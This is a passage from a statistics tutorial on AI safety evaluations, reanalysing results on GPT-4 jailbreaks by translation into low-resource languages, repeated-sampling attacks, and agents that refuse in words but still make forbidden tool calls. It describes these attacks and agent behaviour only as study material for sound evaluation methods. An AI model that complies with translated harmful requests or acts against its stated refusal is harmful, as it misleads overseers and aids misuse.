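The difference comes from the unclear answers: seven in Mandarin, nine in Ukrainian and none in English. GPT-4 therefore refused less reliably in Mandarin and Ukrainian, but the data do not show that it gave more harmful answers. Evaluators need to choose whether to compare refusals or harmful answers before they see the results, since picking whichever one reaches significance is a hidden extra test.

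Unclear answers matter even more in the low-resource languages. In Hmong, GPT-4 refused only 24 requests, and two-thirds of its responses were unclear. It often identified the language or translated the request into English instead of answering. As with GPT-3.5 Turbo in Wei and colleagues' tests, the lower success rate reflects weak ability rather than safety.

For the languages with the largest gaps, the definition of a harmful answer is a bigger worry than chance. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the 43% rate for Scots Gaelic and found that the answers were generally vacuous or incoherent. The two teams' results differ partly because Yong and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it had even one applicable step. Automated scorers can disagree much more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the success rate on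 the same 150 low-resource cases was 96.0%, 62.7% or 2.7%, depending on the scorer.

Souly and colleagues also point out that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for much the same thing, instructions for making a bomb. Fisher's test treats every response as independent evidence, but a model that mishandles one of these requests in some language may well mishandle others, and 24 requests is more than the difference of 14 between Arabic and English. Yong and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Thai, where GPT-4 gave harmful answers to many of the requests about a single topic, child sexual abuse material. Accounting for these clusters would require the results for each request, which their paper does not include.

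### Pairs of answers and the McNemar test

A second limitation of Fisher's test is that it treats the English and Mandarin responses as coming from separate sets of requests, although GPT-4 got the same 520 requests in both languages. The standard test for such paired data is the McNemar test.

For each request, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in both languages, in neither, only in Mandarin or only in English. The test uses only the last two groups, called discordant pairs, because the first two give no information about which language is worse.

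If the languages are equally safe, a discordant pair is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Let *b* be the number of requests with a harmful answer only in Mandarin and *c* the number with one only in English. The exact McNemar test asks how often *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as *b* to *c*. If *m* is the smaller of the two numbers and the two are not equal, the p-value is

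2 × [C(*b* + *c*, 0) + C(*b* + *c*, 1) + … + C(*b* + *c*, *m*)] / 2^(*b* + *c*).

The published table gives the totals, 14 for Mandarin and five for English, but not how many requests the two have in common. That overlap could be anything from zero to five, and the p-value depends heavily on it:

| Harmful in both languages | Only in Mandarin | Only in English | Exact McNemar p-value | Mid-p version |
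|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 5 | 0.064 | 0.041 |
| 1 | 13 | 4 | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

All six rows are consistent with the published percentages. The gap is not significant in the first row even before correction, but in the last row it remains significant after a Bonferroni correction. If Mandarin keeps its place in Holm's order, where the threshold is 0.0167, its gap is significant under the exact test only if the overlap is at least four requests.

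The overlap is probably more than zero, because some requests are milder than others, and GPT-4 is more likely to answer a request in Mandarin if it answers it in English. If harmful answers fell on requests at random in each language, the expected overlap would be 14 × 5/520, or 0.13 requests. The first row is therefore roughly what would happen if the two languages were unrelated, which is why its p-value of 0.064 is close to the 0.061 from Fisher's test.

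The paper gives some evidence that harmful answers tended to repeat on the same requests across languages. The four high-resource translations produced 70 harmful answers between them, on at most 57 different requests. If harmful answers had occurred independently in each language, they would have fallen on about 67. This makes the lower rows of the table more plausible but doesn't show which one is correct.

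The missing information matters less for Italian and Arabic. Whatever the overlap, Italian's exact p-value is at least 0.5, and Arabic's is between 0.0001 and 0.0066, which passes the Holm correction. Ukrainian's could be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.14.

The last column of the table uses mid-p, a variant of the test that subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the two-sided p-value. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend it because the exact test is too cautious. The exact test is cautious because it can produce only a few different p-values. With 19 discordant pairs, a split of 14 to 5 gives 0.064 and the next possible split, 15 to 4, gives 0.019, so an evaluator who uses a 0.05 cutoff would get a false alarm only 1.9% of the time.

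Fagerland and colleagues calculated the false-alarm rate at the 5% level in 9,595 scenarios with between 10 and 100 pairs. The rate averaged 2.0% for the exact test and 3.5% for the mid-p test. The mid-p test never exceeded 5%, though this isn't guaranteed in general. In one of their examples, a study of 21 children before and after a stem-cell transplant, seven children developed a lung problem and one lost it. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p test gives 0.039.

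The mid-p test is the better default, but evaluators should commit to it in advance because the choice of test can change which gaps count as significant. With no overlap, switching from the exact test to mid-p lowers Mandarin's p-value from 0.064 to 0.041 and Arabic's from just above the Bonferroni threshold to just below it.

Publishing the label for each request in each language would settle all of this. For this study, the file would have 520 rows and 13 columns and need not include any harmful answers. Chandrahas had the same problem with the MMLU scores. His library includes paired tests, but he had to use a weaker unpaired one because only overall accuracies were public. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many flaws in published success rates cannot be corrected afterwards without very detailed logs, so they ran new experiments for their own paper.

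### Success in any of several languages

The best-known number from the paper is 79%, the success rate of a "combined attack" in the four low-resource languages. Yong and colleagues counted this attack as successful on a request if GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one language of the group. Wei and colleagues had counted success across their attack styles in the same way. The rate for Zulu alone was 53%. The combined rates for the mid-resource and high-resource groups were 22% and 11%.

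A combined rate cannot fall as languages are added. A request that GPT-4 answered harmfully in Zulu still counts as a success if GPT-4 refuses it in Hmong, and a harmful answer in Hmong to a request it refused in Zulu adds a success. The combined rate is therefore at least the highest single rate in the group and at most the sum of the single rates.

Where the true figure falls between those limits depends on overlap. If the languages were unrelated, the combined rate would be one minus the product of the shares of requests without a harmful answer. For languages with rates *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, that is

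1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₖ).

| Group of four translations | Highest single rate | Combined rate if unrelated | Reported combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | 53.1% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| Mid-resource | 13.3% | 29.5% | 21.9% |
| High-resource | 6.5% | 12.9% | 11.0% |

All three reported rates are below the figure for unrelated languages, again because some requests produce harmful answers in several languages.

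Suppose a model gave harmful answers to 1% of requests in every language, about the same as GPT-4 in English, and harmful answers in one language were unrelated to those in another. The combined rate would be 4% for four languages and 11% for twelve, which is what Yong and colleagues report for their high-resource group. It would reach 54% for 77 languages, the number of low-resource languages that the translation service covered at the time. The combined rate would mostly measure how many languages the evaluator had tried. In practice, harmful answers overlap across languages, so the rate would still rise, but more slowly. Combined rates are therefore not comparable between groups of different sizes.

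The paper's groups are the same size, so the comparison between 79% and 11% is fair. The high-resource group may also include English, which is on the paper's list of high-resource languages. If so, the extra language can only have raised the 11%, so the difference between groups of four would be slightly larger than reported.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe the same problem with repeated attempts in a single language. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. They chose 392 because one published study used the best of 392 responses per request for its own method but a single response for a rival, then reported success rates of 89% and 31%.

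They also tested repetition alone by putting 160 requests, without any jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The strongest of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries. The two studies did not use identical judges, and many of the 160 requests were not very harmful, but the result suggests that attacks using many tries should be compared with plain repetition as a baseline.

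Yong and colleagues' comparison of the 79% with other attacks needs the same care. They tested four known jailbreak styles in English on the same version of GPT-4, and they describe their translation attack as on par with such methods or better. The best of the four, AIM, succeeded on 290 requests (55.8%), but the combined attack had four tries per request to AIM's one. With one try each, translating into Zulu succeeded on 276 requests, slightly fewer than AIM, and the difference is well within chance (p ≈ 0.4).

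A fairer comparison also gives each request a try in all four English styles. The paper does not report that combined rate, but the number of successful requests must be between 290, the count for the most successful style, and 290 + 62 + 13 + 1 = 366 (70.4%), the sum of all four counts. The four low-resource languages together succeeded on 411, so the translation attack succeeded on 45 to 121 more requests when both had four tries. The labels for each request would give the exact difference. They would also give the combined rate for any two or three languages, so that groups of different sizes could be compared at the same number of tries.

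## Six models under three system prompts: how small a gap a test can detect

The tests so far all started from finished results, but the number of requests matters most earlier, while evaluators can still add more. A result of "no significant gap" also means little unless the reader knows how small a gap the test could have detected, which depends on that number. *Mind the GAP*, from February 2026, is one of the few safety papers to state this figure, and gives it as 10 to 13 percentage points.

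### Eighteen planned comparisons

The study tested agents, models that can reply in text and also use software tools, for example to query a database. An agent can decline a request in words but run the forbidden query anyway, and the "GAP" in the title refers to this mismatch.

Six models worked in six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and law, with seven harmful scenarios in each field. Every scenario ran under three versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. The neutral version only set out the model's role. The safety version added an instruction to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and the tool-encouraging version told the model to call its tools first and use all of them. The main outcome was the share of responses with no forbidden tool call:

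| Model | Neutral | Safety | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Comparing three prompts two at a time gives three tests per model and 18 in all. Every test had a p-value below 0.05. A Bonferroni correction lowered the threshold to 0.05/18, or about 0.0028, and 16 tests remained significant. The two that did not were for Claude's six-point gap between the neutral and tool-encouraging prompts (p = 0.007) and Kimi's five-point gap between the same two prompts (p = 0.017).

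A very small p-value does not show why two results differ. DeepSeek did far better when the prompt encouraged it to use tools (p ≈ 10⁻³²), but mostly because it used them less. The share of its responses with no tool call rose from 7% to 35%, and a response with no tool call cannot include a forbidden one.

### From standard error to sample size

Suppose evaluators collect *n* independent responses in each of two conditions. The true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the true gap is δ = *p*₂ − *p*₁. The standard error of the observed gap is

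SE = √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*).

An observed gap is significant at the 5% level when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Over many repeated tests, the observed gaps would form a bell curve centred on the true gap, δ. If δ were 1.96 standard errors, half of the curve would lie above the cutoff, so the test would have 50% power. For 80% power, 80% of the curve must lie above the cutoff, which puts the cutoff 0.84 standard errors below the centre. δ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

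Writing *z*₁ for the number set by the threshold (1.96 for 5%) and *z*₂ for the number set by the power (0.84 for 80%), the minimum detectable effect is

δ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂) × √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*).

Solving for *n* gives the number of responses needed in each condition:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/δ².

Because *p*₂ equals *p*₁ + δ, the first formula has δ on both sides and is easiest to solve by guessing a value for δ and repeating the calculation until the result stops changing. The sample-size formula can be solved directly. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370 responses per condition, and because the formula divides by δ², detecting half that gap takes roughly four times as many. Both formulas use a normal approximation, which becomes unreliable when failures are rare.

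The minimum detectable effect is larger than the smallest observed gap that can reach significance. With 252 responses per condition and rates near 30%, an observed gap of about eight points is significant, but a true gap of that size would produce a significant result only about half the time.

When both conditions use the same requests, the variance of the request-by-request differences should replace the term in square brackets. Miller gives a formula of this kind that also allows for repeated answers. In his example, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Chandrahas's library uses the simpler two-proportion formula and offers a simulation for conditions that share their requests.

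### Checking the stated figure

A footnote in *Mind the GAP* lists the inputs: 252 responses per condition, a baseline of 30%, 80% power and a threshold of 0.05. With these, the formula gives 11.9 points as the smallest detectable rise from that baseline, which agrees with the footnote's 0.12. Other baselines give roughly the stated range of 10 to 13 points.

But the stated range does not include the correction for the 18 planned tests, which used a threshold of 0.0028. That threshold raises *z*₁ from 1.96 to 2.99 and multiplies the minimum detectable effect by 3.83/2.80, or about 1.37. At 252 responses, the range becomes about 14 to 18 points.

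The paper also reports the number of responses inconsistently. The methods section gives about 252 per model and prompt, while the results table gives about 756. The design supports the larger number, since six fields, seven scenarios, two wordings of each request, three monitoring modes and three runs multiply to 756. The figure of 252 is the count for a single monitoring mode. The published p-values also fit 756. Claude's six-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.11 with 252 responses per condition, but the researchers report 0.007.

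| Responses per condition | Smallest detectable rise from 30%, threshold 0.05 | Same, threshold 0.0028 |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 20.7 points | 28.2 points |
| 252 | 11.9 points | 16.4 points |
| 756 | 6.8 points | 9.3 points |

The two mistakes have opposite effects. If all 756 responses were independent, which is doubtful, the planned tests could detect a rise of about nine points even after correction, a smaller rise than the researchers claimed they could detect.

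*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. With 100 observations, its minimum detectable effect is 0.28 standard deviations for a single comparison and 0.48 after correcting for multiple comparisons across all 666 pairs of its 37 models.

### Three runs are not three results

Each scenario in *Mind the GAP* ran three times in each configuration, and those three runs form a cluster. If a model makes the forbidden call in the first run, it will probably make it in the second and third too, so the later runs add little information.

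The cost of clustering depends on how alike the responses within a cluster are, which the intraclass correlation ρ measures. It is 0 if two responses from the same cluster are no more alike than two from different clusters, and 1 if they are always identical. Take *m* responses from one cluster, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum contains σ² once for each response and ρσ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of their average:

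(σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Without clustering, the variance would be σ²/*m*. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size. With three runs and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so 252 responses are equivalent to 126 independent ones. At the corrected threshold, the smallest detectable rise from 30% then increases from 16 to 23 percentage points.

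Measured values of ρ vary a lot. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models edited long program files, with 13 replicates per task. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 depending on the model and the outcome, which corresponds to ρ between about 0.12 and 0.95. At a design effect of 12.4, the 13 replicates gave barely more information than one.

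The clusters in *Mind the GAP* contain more than three responses each. One of the three monitoring modes only recorded what the model did, without the model's knowledge, and another blocked forbidden calls after the model had attempted them. So the nine responses to one wording of one scenario (three modes with three runs each) are nearly repeats. The 756 responses come from 84 distinct requests, which come from 42 scenarios. With *m* = 9 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5 and the effective sample size is about 151.

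The same 84 requests also appear under all three system prompts, though, so part of the noise cancels, as it does between languages that share requests. Let ρ′ be the correlation between responses to the same request under different prompts. The design effect for the gap is then approximately

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ − *m*ρ′.

With ρ = 0.5 and ρ′ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.3 instead of 5. If the two correlations are equal, it falls to 1 − ρ, and the test is more precise than one with independent responses. The researchers say that their test understates the standard error because it ignores the correlation between runs. That is true only if the system prompt changes which requests a model fails on, not just how many. The researchers published all 17,420 scored responses, so readers can check whether it does.

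As a check, they also repeated the tests using one randomly chosen run per configuration, for 100 random selections. Thirteen of the 16 significant gaps stayed significant every time, including all six between the neutral and safety prompts. The other three were the smallest, at about 8, 9 and 12 points.

The check is less strict than described. The researchers say it left about 84 responses per condition, but with that many responses and the corrected threshold, the published rates would give only about ten significant gaps. Thirteen would be expected with 252 responses at the corrected threshold, or with 84 at the uncorrected one. If the check left 252, each request still appeared three times, once in each monitoring mode. Gaps of 20 points or more remain significant under any of these readings. Whether gaps below about 12 points are significant depends on correlations that the check did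 not remove.

A plan can state the minimum detectable effect both with and without the design effect. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, gives 0.45 standard deviations for 40 pairs of prompts, or 0.52 after adjusting for the design effect.

Once the results are in, there is no need to guess ρ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reproduces Miller's formula for the clustered standard error:

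SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*).

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores, 1 or 0, of two different responses from the same cluster, *s̄* is the overall average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair within every cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

### Resampling whole clusters

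The cluster bootstrap does the same job by simulation. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, used it to evaluate open-weight models in up to 60 languages. They started from 200 harmful requests and produced up to 15 versions of each in every language, so one original request could have as many as 900 descendants. To calculate an interval for a failure rate, they took these steps:

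1. Draw 200 original requests at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the descendants of each drawn request together, and count them again each time that request appears.
3. Calculate the failure rate on this artificial data set.
4. Repeat 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw the individual responses and so treat the Thai and Swahili versions of one request as unrelated.

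Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the translated requests, with a cluster bootstrap interval of 12.2% to 15.2%. If all 180,000 possible versions were independent, the interval would extend about 0.16 points either side of the rate instead of 1.5. The wider interval is about what 2,000 independent prompts would give, which means a design effect of around 90. With 900 responses per cluster, a ρ of just 0.1 is enough to produce that. The same correlation would hardly matter with only three runs per request.

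Like the ordinary bootstrap, the method gives an interval of zero width when there are no failures. Olmo gave no harmful answer to the 200 original English requests, and the published interval runs from 0.0% to 0.0%, while the Wilson interval goes up to 1.9%. The difference doesn't matter in a comparison with a rate of 13.7%, but it would matter in a comparison of two models that both fail about 1% of the time.

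Evaluators also have to choose what to resample. Neuwinger and colleagues resampled languages when they compared plain translations with versions adapted to local culture. Apertus 8B, a Swiss model, failed 2.25 percentage points more often on the adapted versions, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.2 points. This interval includes the uncertainty from using these 58 languages but not from using these 200 requests, which all the languages share. When the team resampled requests, the interval for the failure rate on the adapted versions alone ran from 8.4% to 16.5%. Comparing the two versions request by request would cancel some of that uncertainty, but the narrow interval from resampling languages does not show that the gap would hold for a new set of requests.

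To estimate the uncertainty in a gap between two conditions, the bootstrap can resample requests, keep each request's results under both conditions together, and recalculate the gap each time. Neuwinger and colleagues did this when comparing adapted requests with and without jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised Apertus 8B's failure rate by 18.0 points (interval 13.8 to 22.1). They changed a smaller Olmo model's rate by −2.6 points (interval −7.1 to 2.0).

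Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, mixed the two approaches when testing defences against harmful requests spread over a conversation. They clustered by request for the average over five test sets but used plain Wilson intervals for each set. One set has 516 conversations, built by applying five attack styles to roughly 104 requests. For an undefended Llama model, its Wilson interval extends 4.3 points either side. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 3 and the true margin about 7.4 points.

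### Power worked out from the result

*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested whether models give the same moral advice when the wording changes but the logic does not. For example, a model that agrees someone "should" do something should also disagree that they "should not". Elkins and Chun put 14 dilemmas to 23 models in four framings and collected 30 answers per framing. Their index for each model and dilemma was the highest rate of endorsing the action across the four framings minus the lowest. The average index was 0.52.

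Their power analysis gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.30. They note that the observed effect of 0.52 is 1.7 times as large, calculate an "achieved power" above 99%, and conclude that 30 answers per framing were enough.

Power calculated from the observed effect is only the p-value in another form. In a test based on the bell curve, an observed gap of *z* standard errors gives an "observed power" equal to the share of a bell curve centred on *z* that lies beyond the cutoffs at ±1.96. The p-value also depends only on *z*, so each p-value corresponds to exactly one observed power:

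| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.005 | 80% |
| 0.001 | 91% |

Observed power is high whenever a result is clearly significant and below 50% whenever it is not significant. Saying that a non-significant test had "low power" in this sense therefore doesn't show whether there was no gap or the test was too small. The minimum detectable effect avoids this circularity because it depends on the sample size, threshold and baseline, not on the observed gap, so it is valid even when calculated after the test.

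In the framing audit, the two numbers being compared are also on different scales, so their ratio of 1.7 has no meaning. The 0.30 is Cohen's *w*, an effect size for chi-square tests. For four framings with equal numbers of answers, *w* is the standard deviation of the four endorsement rates divided by √(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)), where *p̄* is their average. The index is the difference between the highest and lowest rates. Endorsement rates of 24%, 50%, 50% and 76% have an index of 0.52 and a *w* of 0.37. Rates of 0%, 0%, 0% and 52% have the same index but a *w* of 0.67.

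The sample was still adequate for an effect of average size. Any four rates with an index of 0.52 have a *w* of at least 0.37, which gives a power of about 94%. The claim that 30 answers suffice for all effects of 0.30 or more is wrong if it refers to the index, because the test would miss the difference among rates of 35%, 50%, 50% and 65% slightly more than half the time.

Chance alone also pushes the index above zero. A model with a 50% chance of endorsing an action under every framing would be perfectly consistent, but with 30 answers per framing its four observed rates would still differ, and the index would average about 0.19. Elkins and Chun count anything below 0.2 as robust, so an index just above 0.2 may be due to chance alone. An average of 0.52 is well above that threshold.

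A confidence interval for the gap is useful after a test. *Mind the GAP* also tested whether blocking forbidden tool calls made models attempt fewer of them, with about 252 responses on each side of the comparison. None of the six models showed a significant change, and the largest difference was 4.5 percentage points. With rates near 30%, the 95% interval around that difference runs from about −3.5 to 12.5 points. The paper concluded that the test detected no deterrent effect, but that a small one could still exist.

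## Harmful words drawn as ASCII art: 763 tests on small cells

Each rate in the planned comparisons of *Mind the GAP* rests on at least 252 responses. Hua and West (2026), in *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art*, collected about 25,600 responses but spread them over so many conditions that each rate in their comparison of English and Chinese rests on only 20. They corrected all 763 tests together and concluded that language differences were "largely absent". The data do not support that conclusion, because 20 words per language are too few to rule out large gaps, and the correction gives a weaker guarantee for the language tests than it appears to.

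### Eight models, eight drawing modes, ten resolutions

Some websites screen posts with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The team tested whether these models notice harmful words drawn as ASCII art, which is a picture made of typed characters. They drew 20 harmful words in each language at ten resolutions and in eight modes, which differ in the characters that fill the picture, such as solid blocks, digits or English words. Eight models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4o mini, labelled the emotion of each picture as positive, negative or neutral. The filler is never negative, so the team counted a negative label as a detection. The detection rate ranged from 6.2% when English words filled the picture to 45.3% when solid blocks did.

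The 763 tests fall into three groups:

- 62 trend tests, one for each model and mode, checked whether the detection rate falls or rises steadily with resolution. Two of the 64 combinations had nothing to test, because Mistral Small never detected a word in them.
- 61 logistic regressions, which model how a probability depends on another variable, tested the same relationship on the same responses.
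- 640 language tests compared English with Chinese, one for each cell (a combination of model, mode and resolution).

After correction, 37 trend tests, 36 regressions and 30 language tests were significant, 103 in all.

### Controlling the share of false alarms

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm in the family. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict aim. If *R* tests come out significant and *V* of them are false alarms, the share of false alarms is *V*/*R*, or zero if *R* is zero. The false discovery rate is the average of this share over many repetitions of the whole study.

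Their procedure keeps this rate at or below a chosen level, here 5%:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the *i*-th p-value the threshold *i* × 0.05/*m*.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold.
4. Declare that gap real, along with every gap that has a smaller p-value.

Here are five invented p-values with the thresholds for both methods:

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
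|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

Under Holm's method, testing stops at the second p-value and only one gap counts as significant. Benjamini-Hochberg uses the last p-value that meets its threshold, which is the fourth, so four gaps count as significant. These include the second, although its p-value of 0.025 is above its own threshold of 0.020.

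The thresholds come from an estimate of the share of findings that are false alarms. If no gap were real, *m* tests with a p-value cutoff of *t* would produce about *m* × *t* false alarms. If *r* tests pass the cutoff, false alarms make up at most about *m* × *t*/*r* of the findings. The procedure picks the cutoff that gives the most findings while keeping this estimate at or below 5%. In the example, the estimate is 5 × 0.035/4, or 4.4%. For Hua and West, setting 763 × *t*/103 equal to 0.05 gives a cutoff of about 0.0067.

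With Benjamini-Hochberg, a list of 103 findings can be expected to contain up to about five false alarms, though a particular study may have more. The guarantee matches Holm's only when no gap is real, because then every finding is a false alarm. Benjamini and Hochberg proved the guarantee for independent tests. It also holds under a kind of positive dependence, which is plausible here because the tests share words and images.

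The choice between the methods depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Benjamini and Hochberg suggest their method for screening, where a later round will remove a few false leads, and the older, stricter kind of correction where one error would make the overall conclusion wrong. An evaluator choosing which languages to retest could reasonably use Benjamini-Hochberg, but a public claim that a model is less safe in Arabic needs the stricter kind. For GPT-4's twelve languages in 2023, the choice makes no difference, because Mandarin's p-value of 0.061 is also above its Benjamini-Hochberg threshold of 0.042.

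The choice between Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg matters far more with 763 tests on small cells. Holm's first threshold would be 0.05/763, or 0.000066. If a model detected none of the 20 English words in a cell, it would have to detect 12 of the 20 Chinese words for the difference to be significant at that threshold, but only eight at the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff.

### One correction for three kinds of test

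The 5% guarantee applies to the whole list of 103 findings and not to each group within it. Multiplying the number of tests in each group by the cutoff gives the most false alarms that chance should produce there on average:

| Group | Tests | Significant | Expected false alarms, at most | Share of findings | Cutoff if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend tests | 62 | 37 | 0.4 | 1% | at least 0.030 |
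| Regressions | 61 | 36 | 0.4 | 1% | at least 0.030 |
| Language tests | 640 | 30 | 4.3 | 14% | at most 0.0023 |
| All | 763 | 103 | 5.2 | 5% | 0.0067 |

Up to 14% of the language findings could be false, almost three times the nominal 5%. The true figure is probably lower, because Hua and West used Fisher's exact test in 503 of the 640 cells, and that test is conservative when there are few words. For example, in a cell with eight detections, only an eight-to-zero split passes the cutoff, and such a split occurs by chance 0.33% of the time instead of 0.67%. The expected number of false alarms is therefore probably closer to two than four.

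Pooling made the language cutoff about three times as lenient as it would have been alone, and the trend cutoff more than four times as strict. A cell with eight detections in one language and none in the other has a p-value of 0.0033, so it passes the pooled cutoff but would fail a separate one. Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, found the same distortion when comparing brain scans of dyslexic children and others at 15,443 locations. A single analysis at the 10% level flagged 198 locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses of the two halves flagged 281 in the front and none in the back.

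When groups of tests are pooled, easy findings in one group raise the cutoff for every other group. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) quotes a 2001 warning by the statisticians Finner and Roters that experimenters could exploit this. By adding a hypothesis that is almost sure to pass, experimenters could test the one they care about at twice the stated level. Hua and West's pooling had a similar effect, presumably by accident. Their regressions mostly repeat the trend tests, so a single strong effect of resolution could count as two findings and raise the cutoff for the language tests twice.

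The remedy is to run the procedure separately on each group. Efron argues that this is legitimate for false discovery rates and doesn't inflate the overall rate as long as a reasonable number of findings is expected in each group. Splitting a Bonferroni correction in two, by contrast, doubles the risk of a false alarm unless each half uses a stricter significance level. In their own paper, Benjamini and Hochberg identified four families of tests in a trial of heart-attack drugs and applied their procedure to just one, a set of 15 comparisons of deaths and other events.

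Hua and West do interpret the three groups separately, on the grounds that they differ in type and power, but only after the common cutoff had decided which tests were significant. Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, show that a pooled rate can be a poor guide to individual groups. In their example, 20 groups each have one true and one false finding, and another 20 each have 18 true findings. Only 5% of the 400 findings are false, but the average share of false findings per group is 25%.

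Separate corrections still aren't enough if evaluators choose which groups to discuss after seeing the results. The emoji and Chinese-words modes had the most language findings, seven out of 80 each. Benjamini and Bogomolov multiply the 5% level by the share of groups selected, so an evaluator who singled out those two of the eight modes would test within each at 1.25%. *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (Goeman, de Heide and Solari, 2025) constructs methods that control the false discovery rate for many possible subsets of findings at once, so researchers can choose among them afterwards.

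### Are language differences "largely absent"?

Hua and West base this reading on the small share of significant language tests, 4.7%. That is close to the usual 5% false-alarm rate, but the study's cutoff was 0.0067, so chance alone should have produced at most about four significant results, and the study found 30. All the cells reuse the same 40 words, so one unusually easy word could cause several false alarms. The excess is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the 640 tests were independent, but it still suggests real gaps in some cells.

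The other 610 tests show very little. For two sets of 20 words, assuming the largest possible variance, the formula for the minimum detectable effect gives a true gap of about 44 points for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level, and about 56 points at the pooled cutoff. The formula is only approximate for such small samples. If a model never detects the English words, an exact calculation at the pooled cutoff gives a required Chinese detection rate of about 47%. If the true Chinese rate were 30%, the test would miss the gap about three times out of four.

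Many cells could not have produced a significant result. If a model detects seven words or fewer across both languages, even a seven-to-zero split gives a p-value of 0.0083, which misses the cutoff. In the English-words mode, the average cell had between two and three detections in 40 pictures. For Mistral Small, 20 cells had none. Evaluators could leave out cells with fewer than five detections before correcting for multiple comparisons, since these can never reach 0.05. Choosing cells by their total number of detections does not favour either language, and testing fewer cells would make the correction less severe for the rest.

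A confidence interval shows the uncertainty better than a count of significant tests. If a model detected 4 of 20 words in each language, the observed gap would be zero, but its 95% interval would run from roughly −25 to 25 points.

Suppose the true detection rate were 10% in English and 30% in Chinese in every cell, a gap large enough to matter for content moderation. With Fisher's test throughout and the pooled cutoff, only about 29 of the 640 cells (4.6%) would be significant. Hua and West found 30, which is about what such a gap would produce, though it doesn't show that the gap exists.

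Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect is a well-known mistake. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reminds biologists that an ordinary p-value can count against the idea of no effect but never for it. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* criticises a study of wild salmon for rejecting three hypotheses about the toll of fighting off a virus because its results were not significant.

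Hua and West also contrast the 4.7% with the roughly 60% of trend tests and regressions that were significant, and conclude that resolution matters and language mostly doesn't. But the contrast partly reflects how much data each kind of test had. A trend test had about 400 pictures (40 words at ten resolutions), while a language test had 40. The same words were also used at every resolution, so noise from word difficulty partly cancels in comparisons between resolutions. It doesn't cancel between English and Chinese, because their words differ.

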